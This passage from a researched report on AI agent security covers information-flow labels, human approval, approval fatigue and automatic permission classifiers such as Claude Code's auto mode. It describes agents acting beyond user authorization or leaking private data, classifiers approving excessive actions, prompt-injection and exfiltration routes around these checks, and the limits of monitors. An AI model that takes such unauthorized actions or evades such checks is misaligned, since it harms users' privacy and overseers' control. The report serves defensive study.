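| Untrusted and public | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | No | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

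The last row is Willison's lethal trifecta. Flowsh let agents finish every task that did not combine outsiders' text with private data, but when a task did, more than three quarters of the runs failed unless someone could approve exceptions. The sample is small, with 27 runs from nine tasks, but the failures occurred where the theory predicts. Triage with access to private code belongs in this row.

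The perfect approver in these tests was a program that always denied the attack and allowed everything else. With it, Flowsh completed 88.2% of all runs and asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task. The lax sandbox needed 6.7 when it had to ask about every action it could not guarantee was safe.

Robust declassification protects against attackers but not against an agent's own mistakes. The agents in PixelLeak published private screenshots while doing what trusted users had asked, so the rule would have allowed this. Kim and colleagues note that an owner can remove the exception for trusted data. Flowsh would then block these leaks too, but it would also block the maintainer's release notes until someone approved them.

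### What the guarantees assume

A proof or a 0% attack success rate applies to a system whose labels are correct, and labels can become wrong without an attack. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the record omits the stranger. Conflux's proof therefore assumes that the record for a new document includes everyone whose text went into it. It also assumes that the system records anyone who controls which messages arrive. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, an attacker runs a relay that delivers one honest message and holds back another that contradicts it. The delivered message has a truthful label, but the attacker has still influenced what the agent will do.

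Labels can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives one label to everything from the same web address, so data fetched from GitHub has the same label whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it. In the tests, Flowsh also treated package repositories as trusted, although anyone can publish packages on a site such as npm. If an agent with a trusted context installs a malicious package from one of these repositories, the package counts as trusted too.

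The guarantees also require complete mediation, a check on every access. Flowsh achieves this by blocking the routes it cannot monitor. It ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes. This caused 21 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, where some tasks need a server to keep running in the background. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, custom jobs can bypass the checks. Conflux does not cover what someone could infer from timing or error messages. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes, as earlier systems do, that the tools are trustworthy.

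Finally, somebody has to write the policy. Flowsh needs a list of the files that only trusted data may change and the sites that may receive each kind of data. Conflux avoids a separate policy by using the permissions a company already has, but if those are too generous, it will allow actions the company would not want. Even a monitor that applies every rule correctly will let an agent post customers' error logs publicly if the company forgot to mark their folder as private.

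## Human approval and its limits

A secrecy label can show that a reply draws on a private file, but someone may still have to decide whether the reply can be made public. A fixed rule cannot make that decision if it depends on facts that no software has on record, such as a plan to announce a new feature tomorrow. Human approval leaves the decision to a person with the authority to make it.

Suppose a triage agent has drafted a public reply to a stranger's issue and included a paragraph from a private design note. A maintainer who approves the reply releases the paragraph, whether or not they notice it. Approval protects the note only if the maintainer sees the actual text and its destination, understands what the text reveals and has time to think. Approval requests must also be rare enough that the maintainer can pay attention to each one.

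### Actions, plans and finished drafts

A product can ask for approval of each action, of a plan or of a finished output.

If the maintainer approves each action separately, they might let the agent open the design note and, ten minutes later, let it post a comment. Both requests could look reasonable, but the maintainer would not see that the comment contains text from the note unless the second request included the full comment and its sources.

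A plan comes earlier and shows the steps together, so the maintainer might notice that a public task involves private notes. But no draft exists yet, so the maintainer cannot tell which paragraph the agent will quote. People seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot security problems.

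Reviewing the finished output suits the design note best, because the maintainer can read the whole reply before anyone else does. GitHub's optional approval step allows this review before the write job posts anything. The review cannot protect data that has already left by another route, such as a web request.

Developers often combine different ways of overseeing an agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end, using simulated jobs such as shopping and image editing. According to Salerno and colleagues, its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. However, the errors in that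 study were ordinary mistakes, not leaks of private data.

### What the reviewer can see and understand

Many approval requests leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, permission to run a setup script looks routine but covers whatever the script contains.

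An approval request that says only "Post a comment on this issue?" would not help the maintainer decide, because it leaves out what the agent would post. Showing the full reply is better, but a maintainer who has never read the private design note would not recognise a paragraph taken from it. Software that tracks secrecy labels could name the note as the source in the request.

Some risky actions never trigger an approval request. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load an outside image and send private data to an attacker. The exemption probably seemed safe because the user was the only named recipient.

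People can also miss a leak even when they can see the full text and the recipient. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave 300 people a task such as answering a message from their mother about work. Participants wrote their own reply, then compared it with an agent's draft that contained private details, such as confidential information about their employer. The researchers mentioned privacy only after participants had chosen between the two replies, then asked them to rate how harmful each disclosure would be.

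Participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the harmful details, by the participants' own ratings. The share rose to 38.4% when the researchers instead counted the agent's draft for everyone who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also did so for people who liked both drafts equally. Most participants judged the drafts on qualities such as tone. The study used older models, and the researchers deliberately chose drafts that leaked, so it doesn't measure how often agents leak today. But it suggests that a maintainer who reads the triage reply for accuracy and politeness may approve the private paragraph.

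Warning people about unnecessary disclosure helps only if they can recognise it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, warned 205 participants that an agent might ask for data it did not need. Participants refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly judged the data unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it. The maintainer could make the same mistake if the private paragraph answers the stranger's question.

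### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates do not prove carelessness. To test whether users are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that users should refuse.

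In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers each worked on a coding task in a test environment. At some point, the research company running the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than a real maintainer because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but the decline within sessions is still good evidence of fatigue.

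Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and a test with one kind of planted command might not capture that extra care.

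Standing rules should reduce the number of approval requests, but people may not use them to decide anything in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven excessive ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as sending or publishing information.

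| Who decided | Excessive actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, and the difference between this group and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

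Even among people who approved every action, 35% let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. These were separate actions and neither was an attack, but an assistant that can both read private messages and post publicly can leak those messages.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that the interaction between agents and people is a central problem of agent security. Their May 2026 review covered 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent works. None relies on a model alone to check actions against the user's intent, although researchers have often proposed this. Wang, Li and Tian argue for keeping people involved because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things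 only the user knows, and because an attacker can fool a model that checks actions as well as the one that takes them. They concede that current approval systems force users to choose between constant interruption and weak protection. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, likewise found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control across 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents.

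### Automatic approval

In automatic approval, a model decides which actions may go ahead and which need a person's approval. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later releases start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. A classifier decides whether to allow most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps a stranger's text from reaching the classifier directly. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first flagged. When the classifier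 blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

In the triage example, withholding tool results would prevent the classifier from checking whether the proposed reply copied from the design note. It would receive the reply and a record that the agent had opened the note, but not the note's contents. By August, Anthropic had added a check for whether a code upload or pull request goes to a public destination, and a rule that the classifier should never approve sending private data outside. Both should help, but the classifier still has to judge whether the paragraph is private.

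Anthropic's first published tests, from March 2026, show the trade-off between interruptions and missed dangers:

| Test set | Error | After the first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

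The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

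Anthropic's main reason for changing the default is that tired people do worse. In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Another reason for the change is that agents can work longer without interruption.

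An independent test in November had much less favourable results. The automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used deliberately vague requests. For example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's.

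The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits of the user's permission:

| Product | Excessive actions approved, vague request | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
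| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A better model could not have known those rules, and switching to stronger models did not reliably help. This supports Wang, Li and Tian's argument that some decisions depend on information only the user has. But users can often supply that information once, at the start. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The limits in this test were complete and correct, but a hurried user's instructions may not be.

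### Willison's objection

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He had already written in March that he trusts a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections far more than a model's judgement.

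Anthropic's strongest evidence that auto mode resists injection is a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Even with permission checks switched off, the latest Claude models let through an average of only 0.09%. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test gives little evidence of what automatic approval adds. The attackers had also optimised their texts against an older model and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Willison asked for independent confirmation. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). The samples were too small to give a general success rate, but they show that some attacks do succeed against auto mode.

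Auto mode is a clear improvement on a person who approves nearly everything, which is the comparison Anthropic makes. Willison compares it with stricter limits on access, and it gives less protection than a token that cannot open the private file. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### Agents that run with nobody present

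A GitHub workflow can start whenever a stranger opens an issue, with nobody waiting to answer a permission request. The same problem arises when a program runs Claude Code without a user interface. If the classifier blocks too many actions, the system ends the process because there is no one to ask for approval.

One solution is to let the agent finish and hold its output for review. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that approving every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. For example, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning. That works well for code, which usually waits for review anyway. But much of the benefit of a triage agent is a quick reply, and a stranger who files a report on Friday evening might wait until Monday to learn that it lacks a version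 number.

Review also takes maintainers' time. If a project receives 40 issues a day and each draft takes a minute to check, someone spends 40 minutes a day on it. If one draft in 1,000 contains private text, that person will see such a draft about once every 25 days, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers' attention tends to lapse when leaks are this rare. An attacker can also open many issues, which increases both the number of drafts to check and the number that may contain a leak.

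The project could require review only for replies written after the agent has opened something private, and post the others automatically. The reviewer would then get fewer requests, and each could show which private source the agent had opened. This works only if private sources are labelled accurately and the agent opens them only occasionally. If it consults the private code for every bug report, every reply will need review. The reviewer must also have the authority to publish that code, which a volunteer who sorts bug reports may not have.
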